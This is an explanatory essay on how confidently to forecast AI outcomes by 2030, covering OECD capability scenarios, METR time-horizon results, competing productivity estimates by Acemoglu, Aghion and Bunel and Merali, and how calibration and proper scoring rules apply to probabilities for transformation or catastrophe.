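# How confident to be about AI by 2030, when the outcome could be little economic value, rapid transformation or catastrophe

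## The range of outcomes for 2030 and what is being forecast

Forecasts for artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030 range from almost no measurable economic effect, to a rapid transformation of the economy, to a role in a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity. Informed people hold each of these views. A forecaster who takes the whole range seriously has to define the outcomes first, then spread probability across them.

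In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini argued for spreading probability across a wide range of outcomes for large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn by predicting text. Carlini would not be surprised if these models outperformed human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years. Carlini would also not be surprised if, after five years, they had improved only in "normal" ways, becoming cheaper and considerably more capable without causing upheaval. Carlini called neither extreme likely and expected something in between.

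The high end of the range remains open because no known law of nature rules it out. Physics explains why towers and hot-air balloons cannot reach the Moon, but nothing comparable is known for language models. Sceptics have proposed limits, and models have since passed several of them. Around 2021, Carlini too believed in a limit, that training on next-word prediction could never produce more than a few paragraphs of coherent text. Developers can also use existing models to make better ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its r1 model by giving an earlier model hard problems and training it towards whatever had produced right answers. Still, the lack of a known limit is weak evidence about how likely the high end is. Carlini believes something will get in the way of exponential growth but does not know what.

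Carlini's case for a plateau is an analogy with crewed spaceflight. NASA's share of the US federal budget rose from 0.1% in 1958 to about 1% in 1961 and 4% in 1965. An intelligent observer in the 1960s could have extrapolated to a Moon base and people on Mars. Instead, the share halved within about five years and never recovered. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody had returned when Carlini wrote. The Moon landings relied on brute-force spending, and Carlini sees the same pattern in language models, where the cost of the most expensive training run rose from a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to a few tens of millions five years later. If investors stop funding this growth, progress could stop well short of what the technology allows.

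Carlini was a week away from joining Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. He disclosed this in the essay and said he had no inside information. A future employee of an AI company has some reason to talk up progress. That possible bias matters for his optimistic argument, but much less for his argument that progress could plateau, which listed an overdue Anthropic model among the possible signs of trouble.

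### Four quantities to keep apart

"AI by 2030" can refer to at least four things. Capability is what an AI system can do in tests. Measured economic value is the value from using AI that national statistics record. Transformation means that AI speeds up economic growth or scientific progress several-fold. Catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, unless a source sets another threshold.

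The broadest economic statistic is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP also rises when people work longer or firms buy more machines. Economists who want to isolate what technology contributes therefore use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. They find its growth by subtraction:

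TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. If output grows by 2.5%, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves TFP growth of about 0.8%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares forecasts of AI's effect on TFP growth, which differ widely even between economists who use the same formula.

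The threshold for transformation is looser, and two common definitions of it differ greatly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, notes that forecasters often put the threshold at a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or at the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour.

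Much apparent disagreement comes from people forecasting different things. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at or above human level in most economically valuable work) by 2030, and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both can be right, and one person can be nearly certain that AI will be able to do most software work by 2030 but give even odds that this will show up in the productivity statistics.

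A new technology can take decades to raise productivity. In US manufacturing, sector-wide gains came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. That lag may be a poor guide to AI, because software spreads faster; Sarma and colleagues point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Catastrophe could come before AI is widely used, because a dangerous capability can do harm while only a few people have it and long before it affects GDP.

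### What a probability means here

A probability for an event in 2030 is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can't be measured by counting repeated trials, as with coin tosses, because 2030 will happen only once. For example, if a sceptic wrote down a set of simple tasks that no model could solve in the near future, Carlini would put 70% on the models succeeding within a year or two. Someone who holds that belief should regard risking 7 dollars to gain 3 as a fair bet.

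For a quantity such as a growth rate or a test score, a forecaster spreads belief over many possible values. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, made in January 2026. METR measures the difficulty of a task by the time a human expert needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Cotra's forecast for the longest such horizon on software tasks at the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, meaning that Cotra thought the true figure was as likely to be above 24 hours as below. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40, so Cotra believed there was a 60% chance that the true figure would fall within that range, which is called a 60% credible interval.

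The median often differs from the most likely value. Time horizons cannot fall below zero but can become very long, which stretches the upper side of the distribution. A lognormal curve, a standard shape for quantities that grow by multiplication, fits Cotra's three numbers closely. It peaks at about 17 hours and has a median of 24 and an average of about 28. Two people with these same beliefs could report 17 and 28 hours if one gave the most likely value and the other gave the average.

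Many of the probabilities in this field come from one organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys. Its panels include superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a US intelligence forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In 2022 the institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where they forecast catastrophic risks and tried to change each other's minds. Since June 2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that puts new questions about AI roughly every month to experts (339 at its public launch), superforecasters and the public.

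Some of the most useful forecasts are conditional, giving the probability of one event if another happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from more than 100 experts, describes a pilot study that used such forecasts. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 8% that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. When asked to assume that AI systems outperform human researchers at month-long research projects, they gave a median of 18%.

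The two numbers constrain each other. Write p for the probability that AI does become that good at research, and q for the probability of the speed-up if it does not. Then

0.08 = 0.18 × p + q × (1 − p)

A forecaster who gives the outcome an 18% chance if the condition holds, but only 8% overall, must think the condition will probably fail. If the outcome has a 3% chance when the condition fails, the condition has a one-in-three chance of holding. Even if the outcome were impossible without the condition, that chance could not exceed 44%. Medians from a group need not fit together so exactly, but quoting the 18% as an unconditional forecast leaves out an assumption that more than doubles the figure.

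### Four scenarios for capability

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has drawn up four scenarios for what AI will be able to do in 2030. Bengio and colleagues present them as follows.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How it could happen | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support | Returns from larger training runs diminish, or investment drops | Passenger aircraft speed, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and levelled off at 500 knots |
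| Progress slows | Useful assistants for computer and web tasks, weak at learning new skills | Scaling still helps, but less, and investors see lower returns | Antibiotic discovery after the 1940s to 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long digital tasks under high-level direction | Computing power and data keep growing, and new methods ease present weaknesses | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
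| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though robots mostly lag | Breakthroughs and AI's own help in building AI add to exponential gains | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

AI progress could plateau for any of three kinds of reasons seen in other fields. The sound barrier and rising drag held back aircraft, antibiotic researchers ran out of easy finds, and NASA, Carlini's example, ran out of money. Only the limit on aircraft came from a law of nature, and nobody has found a similar law for language models.

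*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), the OECD paper behind the scenarios, assigns them no probabilities. It uses evidence up to October 2025, and the experts consulted for it had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of AI progress. Calling a scenario "plausible" therefore means only that the evidence does not rule it out. Nothing in the paper supports giving each of the four scenarios a 25% chance. Which scenarios to include is also a choice. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has slowed, continued and rapidly accelerated trajectories, but none in which progress stops.

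Hobbs and colleagues attach rough numbers to the scenarios, using METR's time horizons. For software tasks at a 50% success rate, they expect a horizon in mid-2030 of 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows and 24 days if it continues. These are 24-hour days, since the 2025 horizon of 137 minutes grows to about 585 hours after eight doublings, one every seven months. Two days therefore means about 48 hours of expert work, which is more than a normal working week.

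The accelerating scenario depends heavily on each doubling coming 10% faster than the one before, an assumption that Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. If each doubling came 30% faster, the scenario would arrive in 2027; at 3%, it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration, in 2037.

All four scenarios describe capability, and the other three quantities can change independently of it. Hobbs and colleagues expect firms to keep adopting existing AI even if progress stalls, so economic value could rise without any gain in capability. They also allow for rapid technical progress with slow public adoption.

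### What the results of 2026 have overtaken

In the OECD's stalled scenario, AI in mid-2030 closely resembles the AI of 2025. For software, that scenario was out of date within months. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. The measurement is noisy, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. But even the lower bound exceeds the 4 hours that the stalled scenario allows for 2030. The interval also includes the 48-hour marker for slower progress, so this result alone cannot distinguish between the remaining scenarios.

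By May 2026 METR was warning that its task suite could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November it published results from a harder set, which includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as evidence that improvement is fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

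A forecaster in December 2026 can therefore rule out capability staying at its 2025 level, at least for software and similar work that a computer can check. Progress could still stop in 2027 or 2028, at a much higher level. It could also remain uneven, as in one OECD variant of the stalled scenario, where AI improves at coding and mathematics but the gains don't carry over to other work. The weak results on judgment fit that variant. However, the variant also has models failing to string steps together over long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a 12-hour horizon.

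Low forecasts of AI's economic effects have held up much better. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper based mostly on analysis completed in June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The effects on the labour market look small and mixed, and the effect on aggregate productivity growth also looks small. They attribute the recent pickup in US productivity mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

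AI systems can have long time horizons and still have small effects on productivity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists reasons why an 8-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The test tasks are self-contained, and the human completion times come from people with little background on the project, closer to new hires than to established staff. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. Institutions add further delays. Bengio and colleagues cite three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and training before hospitals widely use a diagnostic system that already works in research settings.

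Heavy spending on AI has come before the measured benefits. In March 2025 Carlini saw no way that funding would reach hundreds of billions of dollars without clear and obvious benefits to society. Yet Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five highest-spending US companies would have capital expenditure of 736 billion dollars over 2025 and 2026, much of it for data centres. This spending keeps capability growing for now, but progress could still plateau by the NASA route if returns disappoint. It also complicates the economic forecast, since building data centres can raise GDP before the AI inside them adds anything to TFP.

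## What calibrated confidence requires

The evidence leaves room for very different outcomes in 2030, but a wide forecast is not necessarily a good one. Statisticians judge probabilistic forecasts on two properties, calibration and sharpness. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, gives the example of rain, which should fall on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, and the same should hold for every other percentage. About nine in ten of a forecaster's 90% credible intervals should also contain the true value. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast is or, for a yes/no question, how close it is to 0% or 100%.

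A forecast that between 0% and 100% of adults will use AI every week in 2030 is certain to be right but gives no information. It isn't even calibrated as a 90% interval, because such intervals should miss about 10% of the time and this one can never miss. A forecast of 61% to 62% is much more informative, but it is probably wrong. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argue that forecasters should aim to be as sharp as possible, meaning to give the narrowest ranges they can, while staying calibrated.

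Their simulation shows why calibration alone is too weak a test. Each day a computer draws a number representing the current state of the atmosphere, then adds random noise to produce the weather. An ideal forecaster sees the current state and needs a 90% interval about 3.3 units wide. A "climatological" forecaster ignores it, gives the same long-run distribution every day and needs an interval about 4.7 units wide. Both forecasters' intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. Someone who answered every question about AI with the historical average for new technologies might be calibrated in the same way, while ignoring everything known about AI in particular.

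### Carlini's survey

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Carlini asked readers roughly 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. Topics included laundry robots, AI company valuations and the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe. Half the questions called for a probability and half for a 90% interval. Anyone could answer as many or as few as they liked.

Carlini (2025) described the answers a few months later in *AI forecasting retrospective*. One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a major programming contest. The intervals were so narrow and scattered that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever happened, even though any of them could have answered "0% to 100%".

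We can sometimes tell that some forecasts are wrong before the outcome is known. Suppose ten people answer the programming question. Four say 50–70%, three say 75–90% and three say 92–99%. These ranges don't overlap, so at most one group can be right, and at least six people must be wrong.

One question like this does not prove that a group is overconfident, because a single surprise can make many calibrated people wrong at once. Over many questions, however, a calibrated group must be right 90% of the time on average. If at most half the group can be right on a fraction f of the questions, the average is at most 1 − 0.5f, even if everyone is right on the rest. This is below 90% when f is more than 0.2, so the group could not have been calibrated if even a quarter of the interval questions were like the programming one. Carlini found overconfidence on every question, both among people who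 expected AI to put everyone out of work and among those who thought it was a fad.

The respondents were readers of one researcher's website who chose to take part, so the result is weak evidence of how common overconfidence is among professional forecasters. Carlini had not graded any answers because it was too early, and no scores appear to have been published by December 2026.

Results on contest problems do allow an informal check on the programming question. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems and beat every human finalist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that it also won the contest's other division, for open-ended optimisation.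 Ginsburg's *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the best human scored 498.27.

Whether these systems count as "off-the-shelf" is debatable. Ginsburg's was built for the competition. OpenAI's combined extra software with a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which the company was about to release. The question is still open because it concerns 2027, but any interval that stopped well short of 100% now looks likely to be too low.

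### How scoring rules reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. They write scores as rewards. The versions here are penalties, so lower is better:

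Brier penalty = (p − x)²

Logarithmic penalty = −ln(the probability given to what happened)

Interval penalty = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the true value misses the interval)

In the Brier penalty, p is the probability given to an event, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. (Gneiting and Raftery sum over both outcomes, which doubles the penalty.) In the interval penalty, l and u are the interval's lower and upper ends, and α is the probability left outside it, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval.

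A little algebra shows why the Brier penalty rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster has no control over the last term. The term before it is smallest, at zero, when p equals q.

Some natural-looking scoring rules fail this test. One simple rule gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened. Under that rule, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect 0.58 from saying so and 0.70 from claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery showed the effect on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure at sea level, whose typical errors were about 1.55 times the stated spread. Four proper rules gave their best scores when the spread was multiplied by 1.6 to 2.4. The simple rule gave its best score when the spread was cut to a twentieth, so it rewarded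 making already overconfident forecasts much more overconfident.

The interval rule penalizes both width and error. For example, one invented 90% interval for Anthropic's value in late 2026 might run from 300 to 500 billion dollars, and another from 50 to 2,000 billion. The company ended its first day of public trading in November 2026 worth about 1,750 billion, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). The narrow interval misses by 1,250 billion, so its penalty is 200 + 20 × 1,250 = 25,200. The wide interval contains the value, so its penalty is only its width, 1,950. Had the value been 400 billion, the narrow interval would have had the smaller penalty, 200 compared with 1,950.

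Intervals should also be wider when the outcome is harder to predict. Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of making 95% intervals for a simulated series, with 100,000 forecasts each. All three methods produced intervals that contained the true value about 95% of the time. The method that scored best widened its intervals as the uncertainty grew. The method with the narrowest intervals had a slightly smaller average width but scored worse, because its intervals shrank to a single point just when the series was hardest to predict.

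### What a probability near zero commits a forecaster to

Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 5%. Their logarithmic penalties are as follows.

| Forecast | Penalty if the catastrophe happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 5% | 3.00 | 0.051 |

If the catastrophe happens, the 5% forecaster does better by 3.91. If it does not, the 0.1% forecaster does better by about 0.05. Let q be the true chance. The 5% forecast has the lower expected penalty when

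3.91 × q > 0.0503 × (1 − q)

which holds whenever q exceeds about 1.3%. So the 5% forecaster comes out ahead on average even if the true chance is 2%, a figure much closer to 0.1% than to 5% in percentage points. The Brier penalty is more forgiving of small probabilities and puts the break-even point halfway between the two forecasts, at 2.55%.

The logarithmic penalty for an event that occurs grows without limit as its forecast probability approaches zero, and is infinite at zero. Cutting a forecast from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the penalty by less than 0.001 if the event doesn't occur and raises it by 2.3 if it does. The cut therefore lowers the expected penalty only if the true chance is below about 0.04%. A forecaster needs strong evidence to go that low, and finding a catastrophe hard to imagine is not enough.

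This doesn't make 5% the right forecast. If the true chance is 0.1%, the 5% forecaster's expected penalty is about seven times the 0.1% forecaster's. The 5% forecast is better only if the true chance is above 1.3%, and the scoring rule can't be used to determine whether it is.

Waiting until 2030 may not settle which forecaster was better calibrated either. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the outcome favours one over the other. If no catastrophe happens, the evidence favours the 0.1% forecaster by a factor of only 1.05, whereas a catastrophe would favour the 5% forecaster by a factor of 50.

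A comment on the online essay *AI doom and David Hume* describes a consistency check that people can apply today. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe below 0.5% but also sees more than a 10% chance of later having good reason to put it above 5%. These beliefs conflict, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the person might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. That average is more than 10% × 5% = 0.5%, even if the person would put the risk at zero in every other case. The check doesn't work on someone who denies that such evidence could plausibly turn up.

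### Why one interval is not enough

A single interval works well for a distribution with one peak but can badly misdescribe one whose probability sits in separate clumps. Imagine a forecaster who gives an 80% chance that AI will add between 0 and 0.5 percentage points to annual economic growth in 2030, and a 15% chance that it will add 5 to 10 points. Only 5% is left for the gap between them. If probability is spread evenly within each range, the middle 90% runs from about 0 to 8.3 points. A reader would probably take 3 points to be a typical value, though the forecaster thinks anything near it is very unlikely. The middle 60% ends at 0.5 points and leaves out the upper clump. The average, about 1.5 points, also falls in the gap.

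Stating a probability for each of several outcome bands avoids this. The numbers in the two forecasts below are invented to show the method. An outcome that fits more than one row counts only in the lowest one, so each column of probabilities adds up to 100%.

| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Wide forecast | Log penalty | Narrow forecast | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little measurable value: AI adds less than 0.1 points a year to US TFP growth | 25% | 1.39 | 80% | 0.22 |
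| Modest value: AI adds 0.1 to 0.5 points | 40% | 0.92 | 18% | 1.71 |
| Large value: AI adds more than 0.5 points | 28% | 1.27 | 1.8% | 4.02 |
| Transformation: AI at least triples US economic growth | 6% | 2.81 | 0.1% | 6.91 |
| Catastrophe: AI contributes to the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 1% | 4.61 | 0.1% | 6.91 |

The wide forecast puts 93% of its probability on outcomes short of transformation, so it does not treat the extremes as likely. The narrow forecast scores better only if AI adds almost nothing, and then by 1.16. If AI adds more than 0.5 points, as some economists expect, the narrow forecast scores worse by 2.74.

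The logarithmic penalty depends only on the probability assigned to the band that occurs, so it gives no credit for a near miss. For numerical quantities such as growth, forecasters can use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier penalties for every possible threshold, such as whether growth exceeds 1% or 1.1%. Gneiting and Raftery consider credit for near misses especially desirable when a distribution has several peaks. The catastrophe row still needs its own probability because mass death can't be placed on a scale of economic growth.

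### Calibration for events that happen once

A sceptic may object that calibration is meaningless for a one-off outcome, because no single result can make a 6% forecast of transformation right or wrong.

The objection is correct about any single forecast, but calibration is a property of a forecaster's many judgements. Gneiting and colleagues' framework covers forecasts made across times, places or subjects, so the judgements need not be about repeats of one event. If a calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred unrelated claims about benchmarks, revenues and laws, about ten should come true.

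Small samples limit what we can learn from such a record. Carlini's survey had about 15 interval questions, so a calibrated respondent who answered them all should get 13 or 14 right. If the questions were independent, that respondent would have about a 1% chance of getting 10 or fewer right and an 18% chance of getting 12 or fewer, so a score of 12 is weak evidence of overconfidence. But questions about AI are far from independent, because one surprise in the pace of progress can make many answers wrong at once. Testing forecasts of rare events takes a much longer record. Even if a hundred independent events each had a 1% chance, there would be a 37% chance that none happened.

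A good overall record can also hide errors that cancel out. Gneiting and colleagues describe an invented forecaster whose forecasts are all too high, too low or too wide, yet who passes a standard calibration check almost perfectly. Someone could likewise be too optimistic about capabilities and too pessimistic about revenue and still look calibrated overall, so it helps to score each subject separately. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* did this for a survey about 2025 and found that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue growth.

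Forecasters' records can be compared fairly only if they answered the same questions, since some things are easier to predict than others. Even then, a record of forecasting benchmarks and revenues is only indirect evidence about how well someone can forecast catastrophe. It can show that events the person gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, on questions that resolve within a year or two. The same person's 1% estimate for an event with no precedent has to be judged by the reasoning behind it.

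## The low end: little measurable economic value

People who expect little economic value from AI by 2030 may mean that AI is worth little to its users, that its value does not show up in GDP or productivity figures, or that it is worth less than companies spend on it. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

If AI were worth little, people randomly given access to it would work no better or faster than people without it, and customers would gradually stop buying it. Measuring AI's effect on productivity statistics requires knowing how fast productivity would have grown without it. Nobody can observe that, so economists compare firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that adopted it late or not at all. An analyst judging whether AI repays its cost needs the revenues of the companies that sell it and an estimate of what users gain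 beyond the price they pay.

Suppose AI companies spend 100 billion dollars on data centres. Users get services worth 150 billion to them, but competition holds the companies' revenue to 60 billion. Investors lose 40 billion and users gain 90 billion, so society comes out 50 billion ahead even though investors would call this a failure.

Sceptics sometimes conflate claims about overspending on AI with claims about its effect on output. The business scholar Amar Bhidé argued in a 2026 newspaper column, *AI成瘾者不会成为更优秀员工* ("AI addicts will not become better employees"), that language models have too few useful applications to justify trillions of dollars of investment. Bhidé added that wide use of the models may lower output per person. Investors could lose their money even if AI raised productivity a lot, so evidence of overspending does little to support the prediction about output.

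### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which first circulated in 2024. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a task becoming cheaper raises the economy's productivity by roughly the percentage saving multiplied by the task's share of GDP. If bookkeeping takes up 5% of GDP and its cost falls by 10%, the country can produce about 0.5% more with the same resources.

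For AI, the calculation has four inputs:

TFP gain over ten years = GDP share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks that are profitable to automate × average labour-cost saving × labour's share of cost

Acemoglu took the first input, about 20%, from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who counted work as exposed if language models could significantly reduce the time it takes. His figure for profitability, 23%, comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who estimated that US firms would gain from automating only that share of vision tasks at current prices. The labour saving of 27% is the average of savings in experiments on customer service (14%) and professional writing (40%). Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of exposed tasks, so a 27% saving on labour lowers their total cost by about 14%.

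Multiplying the first two inputs gives 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of GDP. A 14.4% saving on that share is 0.66% of GDP. Spread over ten years, this saving from AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

### Why the same formula can give ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula as Acemoglu with different numbers and got 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. The MIT Stone Center compares the two calculations. The last column of the table below starts from Acemoglu's estimate and replaces the inputs one after another.

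| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year gain after replacing this input and those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Average labour-cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

Most of the gap comes from the share of exposed tasks and the share worth automating. Together they multiply the estimate by about 6.5, while the other two inputs multiply it by only about 1.6.

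Estimates of exposure to AI differ largely because studies define exposure differently. Studies that examine individual tasks find that AI could affect about a fifth of them. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who looked at the abilities that jobs require. The 60% is also a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP.

Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on profitability. In using 23%, Acemoglu assumes that AI will be no cheaper to use after ten years than at the start. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which makes about half of the exposed tasks worth automating within a decade in Svanberg and colleagues' model. More recent evidence points to faster declines. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times more efficient each year.

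However, correcting only the cost assumption still gives a low estimate. Replacing 23% with 50% and keeping Acemoglu's other inputs gives a gain of 1.4% over ten years. Even 80%, the highest value Aghion and Bunel consider, gives only 2.3%. To get a large gain from this formula, a forecaster has to assume that AI will affect much more than a fifth of the economy's work. That was a bold assumption about the chatbots of 2023, but it is easier to defend now that AI agents can complete long tasks.

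Aghion and Bunel treat 0.68 as uncertain. Their estimate falls to 0.07 points a year with the lowest inputs they found in the literature and rises to 1.24 with the highest. The MIT Stone Center has also added scenarios by Korinek and colleagues (2026) for the six years to 2030. The modest scenario implies 0.12 points a year, and the more ambitious ones imply 0.51 and 2.10.

Both original estimates leave out AI's effect on science and invention. Aghion and Bunel say their figure could be too low for that reason, or too high because a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs. The formula also counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products. It gives a ten-year average, so if adoption starts slowly, the contribution before 2030 would be smaller than that average.

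### An experimental estimate of 20%

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, put new experimental results into Acemoglu's framework and estimated a productivity gain of about 20% over a decade. In the experiment, Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do professional tasks, which took 26 minutes on average, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Those with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute because they finished acceptable work faster. Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%.

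Merali then projected this trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade. Workers with AI start out 1.813 times as productive as workers without it. If task times keep falling by 8% a year, they become 1.813 / 0.92⁵ = 2.75 times as productive, a gain of 175%. With exposure at 19.9% and labour's share at 57%, the result is

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%

Two changes to the formula account for much of this. Merali uses a 175% gain in speed where Acemoglu uses a 27% cost saving, but a saving can't exceed 100%. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast needs 36% of the original time, which is a saving of 64%, and with that figure the formula gives 7%. Using the logarithm of the speed gain instead, which allows for people buying more of what becomes cheaper, gives about 11%.

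Merali also omits the share of tasks that are profitable to automate, in effect assuming that firms will use AI for every exposed task. Merali's reason is that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage, but firms also pay to integrate AI into their systems and check its work. If half of the exposed tasks are worth automating, as Aghion and Bunel assume, the corrected gain is between 4% and 6%. That is still six to nine times Acemoglu's estimate, even though both use the same exposure.

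Merali's participants used text chatbots with little access to other software, so the results probably understate what the agents of 2026 can do. On tasks that required several steps with outside tools, the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the projection could also be too high, because the tasks were short and it assumes that a trend estimated from 13 models will continue for years.

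One finding helps explain why economic value is slow to arrive. On analytical tasks, the best models alone scored above 6 out of 7, but people using those models scored about 4.3, the same as people using much weaker ones. Participants apparently reworked good output down to nearer their own standard. If employees do this too, better models will save time without improving the work.

### Why measured gains can lag

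Some of AI's value never enters GDP. A free chatbot has no price, so its benefit to users adds nothing to GDP directly. Someone who saves a $500 legal fee by using one to draft a will is better off, but recorded spending on legal services falls by $500. The national accounts also don't measure AI separately, as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis notes in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. The paper therefore estimates AI's effect indirectly, from differences between industries. Its main model links AI to higher productivity, but the result is less robust under a different assumption about when AI became pervasive.

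Free services explain only part of any shortfall, because most of the predicted gains are in paid work. A firm that uses AI to produce more or lower its prices should eventually raise real GDP.

Firms often have to reorganise before AI raises their productivity, and reorganising lowers it at first. Suppose a firm moves 5 of its 100 employees from serving customers to redesigning how the firm works. Hours stay the same and output falls by about 5%, so measured productivity falls. If all 100 can then serve 10% more customers than the firm did before the redesign, productivity rises by 16% from its low point. If most firms in an economy were still reorganising, its productivity figures would make it look as if AI had failed.

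Some evidence suggests that reorganising helps companies benefit from AI. In November 2026 Anthropic's economists published interviews with people at 58 of its US business customers, described in Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. The most valuable uses almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines, and handing out licences and waiting rarely worked. Anthropic sells AI and did not choose a representative sample, so the interviews are weak evidence of the size of the typical gain.

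Electrification shows how long reorganisation can take. Early twentieth-century factories still had the layout of water-powered mills, in which one central shaft drove all the machines and similar machines had to stand side by side along it. Replacing the power source did not change this layout. Aghion and Bunel date the gains from the 1910s, when electrical wiring and small motors gave each machine its own power. Engineers could then arrange machines to suit the work, which led to the assembly line.

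European labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913, 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, and 1.4% from 1933 to 1938. An extra 1.3 points a year for 12 years leaves output per hour about 16% above the earlier trend. Electricity probably didn't cause all of that gain, since Europe was also recovering from a war. Still, a technology can have almost no effect on measured productivity for decades, raise growth for a dozen years, and then stop raising it.

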